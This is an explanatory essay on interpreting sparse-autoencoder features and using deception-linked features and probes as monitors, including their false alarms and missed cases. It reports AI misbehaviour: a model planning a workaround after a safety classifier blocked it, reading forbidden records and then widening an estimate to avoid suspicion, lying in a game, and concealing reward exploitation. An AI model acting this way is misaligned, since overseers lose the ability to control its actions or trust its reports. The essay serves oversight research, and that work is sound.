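Steering shows what a feature can do, while attribution estimates how much it contributed to something the model actually wrote. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, start with a prompt and a completion C. Let L be the model's log-loss on C, which is lower when C is more probable. Let a be the activations at one token of the prompt, and ā the average activations over many prompts. The amount of the feature's direction in a is a·d. The exact measure is how much L changes if this amount is replaced with its average:

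ΔL = L(with ā·d in place of a·d) − L(with a·d)

A positive ΔL means that the direction made C more probable. The post's authors typically use a dictionary of about two million features, and calculating ΔL exactly would take a separate run of the model for each one. They therefore use a first-order approximation:

ΔL ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

The gradient g is the rate at which L changes with each activation, and the same g works for every feature. Suppose a·d is 3, its average is 1, and g·d is −0.2. The attribution is 0.2 × (3 − 1) = 0.4. If L is the negative natural logarithm of C's probability, returning a·d to its average would make C about a third less probable. When a·d is already at its average, the attribution is zero, even if steering along d has a strong effect.

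The approximation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant between a·d and ā·d. If the loss is flat near the current value but steep further away, attribution will miss the effect. The formula also leaves out the encoder and its threshold, so it measures the direction's contribution whether or not the feature fires.

To study a behaviour, Dupre la Tour and Mossing average the attribution over the prompt's tokens, then subtract the attribution for another completion of the same prompt that doesn't show the behaviour. This should remove most of what the two completions share, such as their subject. They then average the results over many such pairs.

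### The "provocative" feature

The researchers applied the method to two misbehaving models. One had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information, and they compared 35 pairs of its completions. The other sometimes validated a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they compared 148 pairs. For each model, they steered with the 100 features that had the largest difference in attribution. They also steered with the 100 features whose activation differed most between the misbehaving model and a well-behaved one, and fewer of those changed the behaviour.

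The same feature came top in both cases. The post calls it the "provocative" feature, based on three kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Top-activating web passages | Long political arguments about policy, government and ideological conflict, with emotional commentary |
| Promoted words | Mostly extreme and negative, including "outrage", "screaming", "unacceptable", "revolt", "utterly" and "evil" |
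| Text written under steering | Provocative, aggressive and incendiary, often with violent or extreme rhetoric |

GPT-5 described the passages and the steered text. The feature also steered the model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other candidate did, increasing misalignment by 53% and undue validation by 40%.

Both could reflect a single concept, heated writing. Political argument is a common kind of heated writing on the web, and heated writing tends to contain the promoted words. The link to validation is less obvious, but "embrace" and "unequiv", the start of "unequivocally", are also among the promoted words and would suit emphatic agreement. A model pushed towards an extreme tone might threaten people in one conversation and fully endorse a user's mistaken beliefs in another.

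Alternatively, the feature might detect political argument while its direction pushes later layers towards extreme language. The published evidence doesn't rule this out, because the top passages are both political and heated.

Testing the feature on a calm summary of a tax bill and a furious restaurant review would help decide between the two accounts. If it fired on the review but not the summary, "provocative" would describe both what activates it and what it does. If it fired only on the summary, the two-function account would be more likely. The single-concept account seems simpler for now, since one word covers all three rows of the table. The 53% figure adds little support, because most judges would call incendiary text misaligned whatever the feature represents. The effect on validation is more surprising and informative.

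### Labels based on outputs

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how often labels based on examples miss a feature's effect. They had GPT-4o mini write descriptions from three kinds of evidence: activating examples, the logit lens, and the tokens whose scores changed most when the researchers amplified the feature on 32 random prompts. They then tested each description in two ways.

- For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to the description, and five that shouldn't. The description passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five.
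- For the output test, a judge saw three sets of texts, one written while the feature was amplified and two while random features were. The description passed if the judge could use it to pick the right set, which guessing would achieve a third of the time.

Descriptions based on examples usually did better on the input test, and those based on outputs usually did better on the output test, with gaps as large as 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of evidence improved both scores, by 6 to 10 points in Gemma 2. Still, the best results on the output test were only about 66% for features of the activations passed between layers.

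The researchers also compared the example-based and logit-lens descriptions of 100 Gemma 2 2B features by hand:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of features |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| The output description is a more general version | 23% |
| The two combine into a fuller meaning, as with business and war | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

Only descriptions that had passed both tests were included, so mismatches may be more common among features in general. If a feature's examples are love affairs and raids, an output description about secrecy would generalise both, which would be evidence that the feature is broad. An output description about soldiers alone would leave the love affairs unexplained.

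The words a feature promotes can also help find texts that activate it but are missing from a collection. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took features that Neuronpedia listed as never firing and built prompts from the words and descriptions that their output methods produced. These prompts activated 62% of such features between layers and 9.1% of those inside layers. Most of the successful prompts contained only one word after the marker that opens a text, so they were not much like natural writing. Still, if a supposedly military feature promoted a word such as "fiancé", that would be a good reason to test it on love stories.

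Output scores also matter for choosing which features to steer with. Arad and colleagues tested this on the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, using an existing benchmark that combines how well steered text includes a concept, how fluent it is, and how well it follows instructions. Dropping features with output scores below 0.1 raised the average benchmark score from 0.293 to 0.546 in layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 in layer 31. These are increases by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with the benchmark's earlier results, which were lower than the researchers' own unfiltered ones. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored above 1.07 in both layers.

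A weak steering effect therefore doesn't show that a feature's label is wrong. For example, one feature in layer 8 fires on "primary". Amplifying it moderately did nothing useful, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". The feature detects a word, and its visible effect is to produce whatever usually follows that word.

### Steering a fiction-and-military feature

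Suppose a feature fires on both romance fiction and covert military operations. Steering with it after a neutral prompt such as "In my experience," should give different results under each explanation:

| Explanation | Expected text |
|---|---|
| A shared concept, such as a secret plan | Hidden plans, including some that involve neither love nor war |
| A shared manner of writing | Scenes, characters and dialogue on any subject |
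| A mixture of unrelated concepts | Romance, soldiers or both, with no consistent theme |
| An accident of which examples someone inspected | Mostly one of the two subjects, or something that neither set of examples suggested |

The mixture is harder to recognise than the table implies. The merged feature in the earlier example had a direction that overlapped by 0.81 with each of the romance and military directions. Steering with it adds both themes at once, although they rarely occur together in real text. The model might respond with a wartime love story, perhaps with smuggled letters, which a judge could easily mistake for a single theme of secret missions.

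Steering with the feature on prompts from a third genre would help show what it represents. If a company's quarterly report turns into an account of a secret takeover, the feature probably represents secret plans. If sweethearts or battalions appear in the report for no reason, the feature is more likely a mixture. Vetter and colleagues made a model misbehave by steering with feature 93143, and for that feature this test would be more informative than counting misaligned answers.

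Attribution could test the same question without forcing the feature on. A researcher could let the model continue a love scene many times and compare continuations in which the couple hide their affair with those in which they announce it, then do the same for a military passage with concealed and open attacks. If the feature's direction favours concealment in both genres, romance or military vocabulary can't easily explain the result, because both continuations in each pair have the same subject.

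A comparison of a feature's effects on the model's output has to include both fiction and military text, because, as *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) notes, a feature can have one clear role within a family of prompts while being polysemantic across the dictionary as a whole.

### Shared effects and varied effects

Two unrelated concepts can affect the model's output in the same way. If a feature mixed bank robberies with artillery, either concept would probably make the text more violent. Steering a feature can also have effects that its examples don't suggest. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet on questions about social bias and politics. Turning up a feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition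 to abortion produced a 21.6% change in how often the model chose anti-immigration answers, compared with 3.9% for a feature about immigration itself.

These side effects can arise in later layers even when a feature is selective, so they don't prove that the features are mixed. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated sentences with known combinations of tense, voice, sentiment and domain, where the domains included news, science and fantasy. Most features they examined in Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B responded to only one of these concepts, yet steering with a feature often changed several.

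A feature's effect can also vary with the text around it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They studied features involved in recalling which country a city is in, using three autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 10,632 features with enough data, only 25 had effects that consistently pointed in one direction. More than half fitted none of the patterns the researchers looked for.

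We should expect this variation from some useful features. A feature that helps the model copy a word must promote "apple" in one text and "car" in another. Likewise, a feature for secret plans might promote "husband" in a love story and "patrol" in a field report. Hoang and colleagues warn that even a feature whose effects fall into distinct groups isn't necessarily polysemantic, because the groups may reflect the wording of the prompts or the position of the token.

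### Strength, layer and broken text

The strength of steering can also change the result. Anthropic found that all 29 features had a similar usable range, with steering factors between −5 and 5. Outside that range, the model's accuracy on general knowledge questions fell sharply.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* that steering a feature can change the meaning of the output as well as its quality. One feature in Qwen3-1.7B was labelled as the model disclaiming thoughts and feelings. Without steering, 87.5% of answers to questions about the model's identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature lowered that figure to 34.4%, although the label implies it should have stayed high, and the model began to describe itself as deep in contemplation. The usual checks for broken text flagged none of the 96 steered answers, but only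 12 were varied and free of repeated phrases, so the change in how the model described itself was partly a symptom of damage from steering.

A Gemma 2 2B feature with a similar label gave a cleaner result. Subtracting its direction raised the share of answers written as "we" from 5.6% to 100%, and the text stayed coherent. But an autoencoder feature's activation is never negative, so a large subtraction can push the model into a state that the feature's firing never produces.

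Ronge and colleagues collected more examples of this fragility in Llama 3.1 8B. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a steering coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A feature for coffee's effects on health made the model mention coffee at 5 and tea at 6, and damaged its grammar at 8. A feature labelled as about pigeons and airborne topics made the model name the American robin at every strength tested.

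Some of these oddities could be due to chance, since the published comparisons show only one continuation per setting, and a small amount of steering may be enough to change which sport the model names. Even so, relying on one steered text can be misleading, because someone who tried the tennis feature only at a coefficient of 1 might have concluded that it represented ball games.

The studies' results also differ on which layers are best. Ronge and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle layers, was chaotic in early ones and had little influence in late ones. Arad and colleagues found the highest output scores in late layers. The difference may come from the models or from the measures, since an output score is high when a feature promotes particular words and could miss a change of theme or style. A storytelling feature, for example, might transform a text without promoting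 any particular word.

A feature's effect needs to be compared with the effects of random directions. Danilov and colleagues steered Gemma 3 4B with 150 random directions, and 86 had an effect consistent enough to pass the test they used for real features. Most of these effects changed between kinds of prompt, and almost none made the text more like a story, whereas 15% to 25% of the selected features did. A visible change in the output is therefore weak evidence about a feature's meaning unless it is specific, recurs across different prompts, and is rare with random directions of the same strength.

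## What goes wrong when a mixed feature is read as one concept?

Researchers rely on a feature's label when they use the feature to find transcripts of a model behaving badly, suppress unwanted behaviour, or explain what a model was doing. If a feature labelled "covert action" also fires on love stories, a monitor based on it will flag harmless conversations, and suppressing it may damage the model's romance writing. If the label is broader than what the feature detects, the monitor will miss cases the label seems to cover.

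### False alarms

Suppose a company uses this feature to monitor a million conversations. The model writes fiction in 5% of them and actually conceals something from the user in 0.01%.

| Kind of conversation | Number | How often the feature fires | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction writing | 50,000 | 10% | 5,000 |
| Real concealment | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Everything else | 949,900 | Never | 0 |

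Only 80 of the 5,080 alarms are real, a *precision* of about 1.6%, so reviewers would have to read about 64 flagged conversations for each real case. Most alarms are false because fiction is 500 times as common as real concealment, even though the feature is eight times as likely to fire on real concealment. The example also understates the problem, because a real feature would sometimes fire on conversations that involve neither. If it fired on 1% of those, precision would fall to about 0.5%.

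Assuming that the model is acting covertly whenever a covert-action feature fires can cause false alarms, even if the feature isn't mixed. A broad feature for covert action should fire on a spy novel, because the novel contains covert action. With a mixed feature, some false alarms will also come from love stories that involve no secrecy.

Filtering out fiction would help in both cases. A filter that removed 99% of the fiction would leave 50 false alarms and raise precision to 62%. But a mixed feature might also fire on ordinary military history, which the filter would not remove. Some users present harmful requests as stories, so the filter could also remove real cases.

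Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found false alarms of this kind with a *probe*, a formula that researchers train on labelled activations to detect a chosen property. They trained it to detect whether the model had been told to be honest or deceptive. It used layer 20 of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the same layer and model as feature 93143, and it flagged many harmless examples of fiction writing. The paper doesn't give a rate for these errors. A probe isn't an autoencoder feature, but both measure activations along a direction that somebody has named. They recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and testing on data that resembles it. Test data for a monitor of real conversations should include a realistic share of fiction.

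A stricter threshold doesn't always improve precision. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe for falsification by AI agents that ranks a random positive case above a random negative one about 98% of the time. The probe detected 56.8% of positive cases at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% at a threshold that allowed 1%. If the same rates applied to the million conversations, the looser threshold would produce about 20,000 false alarms and 57 correct detections, and the stricter one about 10,000 false alarms and 19 correct detections. Precision would fall from 0.28% to 0.19%. Both precision figures are probably too high, since a conversation with many turns has many chances to cause a false alarm.

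It isn't obvious what counts as a false alarm in fiction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that fictional text arguably isn't false at all, which makes it unclear what a correct detector should do with it. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) instead counts a role-played statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as its usual assistant self, on the grounds that users read the same incorrect content either way.

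Researchers tested eight earlier probes on answers from personas such as a flat-earther and a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers both followed the same persona instructions. They then built three tests that separated truth from something that usually accompanies it. In one, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer obeyed it. Every probe failed at least one of these tests, and some had largely learned to detect whether the model was following instructions. Calling such a probe a lie detector is the same kind of mistake as mislabeling a feature.

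### Missed cases

DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labeled as related to deception fire when a model lies. They wrote a game in which the model secretly leads one of two factions and wins if the other players elect it president. The players ask which faction it belongs to, so lying is the easiest way to win. All 38 models they tested lied at least once.

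They then examined Gemma Scope features during these lies. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation" and "falsehoods in political speech" did not fire in most of the examples. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. This may be because the labels came from texts *about* deception, while a model that lies in the game writes something like "I am a Liberal", which doesn't mention deception.

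Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a mathematical reason why a feature might track the words that accompany a behaviour rather than the behaviour itself. They assume that one part of the behaviour is constant, such as a recurring word, and that the rest varies across many orthogonal directions. Minimising the squared error plus a sparsity penalty of weight λ then shrinks the amount in each direction by λ/2, and sets amounts smaller than λ/2 to zero.

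Suppose the recurring part has strength 1. The varied part also has a total strength of about 1, but it is spread over 100 directions, so a typical amount in each is 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the recurring part keeps a strength of 0.8. In the other directions, only amounts larger than 0.2 remain, or about one in 22 if the amounts follow a normal distribution. The varied part loses nearly 99% of its squared length.

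Models can lie in many ways, while texts about lying share words such as "betrayed" and "deceived". An autoencoder might therefore learn a feature for those words and none for lying itself. This is an idealised model of one step of the calculation, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how often it does.

DeLeeuw and colleagues also steered Llama 3.3 70B with more than 100 features that seemed relevant to deception. Turning a single feature all the way down never stopped the model from lying, although the same method did stop it from mentioning bananas. One deception label was somewhat informative, since amplifying a feature for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't. But amplifying a feature labelled "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that resembled public apologies, which nobody would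 have predicted from the label.

In a second experiment, the researchers ignored the labels and compared the activations of all the features together. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that offered it a chance to trade on inside information. On two-dimensional plots, the cases where the model made the trade clustered separately from those where it refused. Some of the features that differed most between the two groups had labels about quantity fields in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades, so a search for "deception" would not have found them.

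The study is reasonable evidence that labels are a poor way to choose features for a monitor, but much weaker evidence that unlabelled activations can detect deception. The separation might reflect differences in prompt wording, and making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The plots also don't measure accuracy on new cases. In the game, most models played only a few times, and the prompt included an instruction to win ruthlessly.

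When a feature like this doesn't fire, it gives a monitor very little information. In the earlier example, a conversation has a 0.01% chance of containing real concealment. If the feature fires in 80% of real cases, that chance falls to 0.002% when it doesn't fire. If it fires in only 10% of them, the chance falls only to 0.009%. The share of real cases in which a feature fires can also differ between groups of users, since some features stop firing when only the script of a sentence changes, as Karne found with Serbian.

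### Side effects

Suppressing a mixed feature affects every concept it represents. The merged romance-and-military feature overlaps by 0.81 with each concept's direction, so subtracting five units of it lowers each by about four units. Someone who did this to stop a model from planning raids would also reduce romance by the same amount as military content.

A feature for a single concept can have side effects too, if its direction overlaps with those of other features. *Signal in the Noise* measured this for 180 target features in Pythia-70M and 480 in GPT-2 Small. For each target, it found other features that had unrelated labels and whose directions overlapped with the target's by different amounts. It judged whether labels were unrelated by comparing their text embeddings.

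They then steered with one of the other features and measured whether the model's next-word predictions moved towards words typical of the target. The predictions moved more when the directions overlapped more, even after they controlled for how similar the labels were. For example, steering Pythia-70M with a feature for particular surnames on the prompt "In the next week, we will go to" raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2. The effects in GPT-2 Small were generally much weaker.

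Some of these pairs are more closely related than their labels suggest. Surnames and cities, for example, are both proper names. Another pair joined a feature for playing cards with one for people who write economic studies, apparently because "Card" is also an author's surname. Two language models checked 459,229 pairs that overlapped strongly in both Pythia and GPT-2 but had dissimilar labels, and at least one of the two checkers found a plausible connection in 27.7% of them.

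In a further test, GPT-5-mini compared a strongly overlapping pair of features with a weakly overlapping pair. The labels within each pair were about equally dissimilar. It picked the strongly overlapping pair as more related 64.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So overlap reflects some connections that the labels don't capture, but most of the overlapping pairs have no known explanation.

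Some of the effects carried over to larger models, but they were small and depended on the subject. The researchers put words associated with the interfering features in front of a prompt and checked whether place names entered the model's top 30 predictions. This worked 28.2% of the time in Llama 3.1 70B, compared with 24.5% for random words, and 20.8% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 18.2%. For colours, the interfering words were no better than random ones in any of the three larger models.

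The researchers also checked for damage to general performance by having Llama 3.1 8B choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. Of 174 steering vectors meant to promote place names, 149 lowered its accuracy, even at a quarter of their original strength. The average fall was 2.77%, from a baseline of 77.2%. Without a comparison to random vectors of the same strength, it's hard to know how much of this came from interference. Either way, the result is a reason to also test a model on unrelated tasks when suppressing a "covert action" feature.

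### Features beside other evidence

A feature's label can still be a useful reason to look more closely at a transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes how the team monitored transcripts from the model's training using features chosen for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation reached the top 1% of a calibration set.

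A Claude-based pipeline then sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The team removed clusters where the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character brought it up. People reviewed the most concerning of the remaining clusters. This filtering and review addresses the kind of false alarm in the million-conversation example, but the card gives only examples of what the process found, without error rates.

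For individual cases, the team compared features with other evidence, including the output of an *activation verbalizer*, an earlier version of the model that the team trained to describe an activation in ordinary language. In one case, a safety classifier stopped the model from adding a dangerous permissions setting to a script. The model then planned a workaround in which the user would add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations fired as it wrote this plan, although the text mentioned none of them.

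Anthropic concluded that the features tracked the model getting around a check, but not a belief that this was wrong. A reader who saw only the features might conclude that the model knew it was doing something wrong, but the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model regarded the workaround as legitimate. Both tools start from the model's activations, so they aren't fully independent, and the verbalizer's descriptions can include false details.

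In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote too broad a search and accidentally saw the answer to its task. No concerning features fired while it wrote the search, but features for cheating and privileged information fired strongly once the answer appeared. Later, the model widened a confidence interval to keep its answer from looking suspiciously exact, and features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation fired. This change within one transcript is more informative than a single high activation, because a feature that simply fired on databases or statistics should also have fired during the search. The model's written reasoning supports the same interpretation.

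Steering a feature for "unsafe and risky code" produced a more surprising result. In one transcript, an early version of the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials it didn't have. Strongly amplifying the feature made the model search less, mainly because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but then the model did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour and stronger amplification reduced it.

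Anthropic's account is that the feature represents both a risky action and the idea that the action is bad. A small amount of the feature makes the model more likely to consider the action, while a large amount triggers a refusal. The ten emotion directions most similar to the feature were all negative and intense, which fits this account, although even the closest three overlapped with it by only 0.13.

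I wouldn't call the feature mixed on this evidence, because a risky action and disapproval of it are closely related. But you can't predict from the label what amplifying the feature will do. Someone who suppressed the feature to make the model safer might also weaken the refusals it helps produce.

Comparing two models on the same text can show how much of a feature's activity comes from the wording. Researchers have trained a version of Llama 3.3 70B to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and to conceal that it does so. In a small experiment, an independent researcher ran 3,573 pairs of answers through this model, with one answer in each pair concealing the objective and the other admitting it. The researcher counted 43 of 65,536 features that fired significantly more on the concealing answers, though at least one of those listed doesn't meet the stated threshold. The table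 shows four of the features that differed, including one that met only a weaker standard.

| Feature | Typical text | Difference in the concealing model | Difference in ordinary Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33404 | Not described | 0.0168 | About 0 |
| 6725 | "As an AI language model, I'm designed to…" | 0.0122 | 0.0015 |
| 53054 | "That's an excellent question…" | 0.0398 | 0.0200 |
| 57634 | Not described | 0.0171 | 0.0283 |

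Ordinary Llama had no training in concealing this objective, so any difference there must come from the text of the answers. Feature 57634 differs even more in ordinary Llama than in the concealing model, so labelling it "concealment" would mistake a way of phrasing answers for something sinister. Feature 33404 is a better candidate for a feature that the training introduced, but the experiment didn't test what it does. The overall signal also disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of only the final answers, so reports of such features need to specify which tokens were measured.

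### What to report about a feature

Most of the errors above would be easier to avoid if each label came with a short summary of the evidence for it. The table lists what that summary should include and gives the information available for feature 93143.

| What to state | Feature 93143 |
|---|---|
| The text collection, and how often the feature fires in each genre | 24,576 short passages from a version of the Pile; 0.137% of tokens overall, with no rates by genre |
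| How many examples the labeller read, and from which part of the activation range | Four automatic labels, probably based on the strongest activations |
| Counterexamples, and how hard somebody looked for them | None in the study by Vetter and colleagues |
| The effect on the model's output | Steering made 12.5% of answers misaligned and 9.2% incoherent |
| Rival descriptions, and any test that compared them | Crime, secret missions, suspenseful narration or a mixture; no such test |

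Rates for each genre would let a reader estimate false alarms for a different mix of text, as in the million-conversation example. The account should also give the feature's dominance, because descriptions of the most dominant features tend to be slightly less accurate.

Counterexamples are probably the most neglected item. Ma and colleagues studied features that fired more on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. They inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning, which activated 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. For each remaining feature, a language model wrote texts without reasoning that activated it and paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. No feature met all the researchers' criteria for representing reasoning.

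Those criteria are strict, and a determined search will find exceptions to almost any label. A feature that fires on "wait" could still be a useful sign of reasoning in ordinary text. The account should therefore include how many attempts it took to find each exception and how common such cases are likely to be in practice. For example, it should include "fires on 3 of 40 business reports without a secret plan" rather than "some exceptions".

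A report of the output effect should include the steering strength, the share of incoherent answers, results for random directions of the same strength, and performance on unrelated tasks. A proposed label should come with at least one alternative and a passage for which the two labels predict different activations. For feature 93143, a label in this style might read: "Heists, assassinations and raids in a sample of the Pile. Could be crime, secrecy or a suspenseful style. Not tested on romance, business text or official reports."
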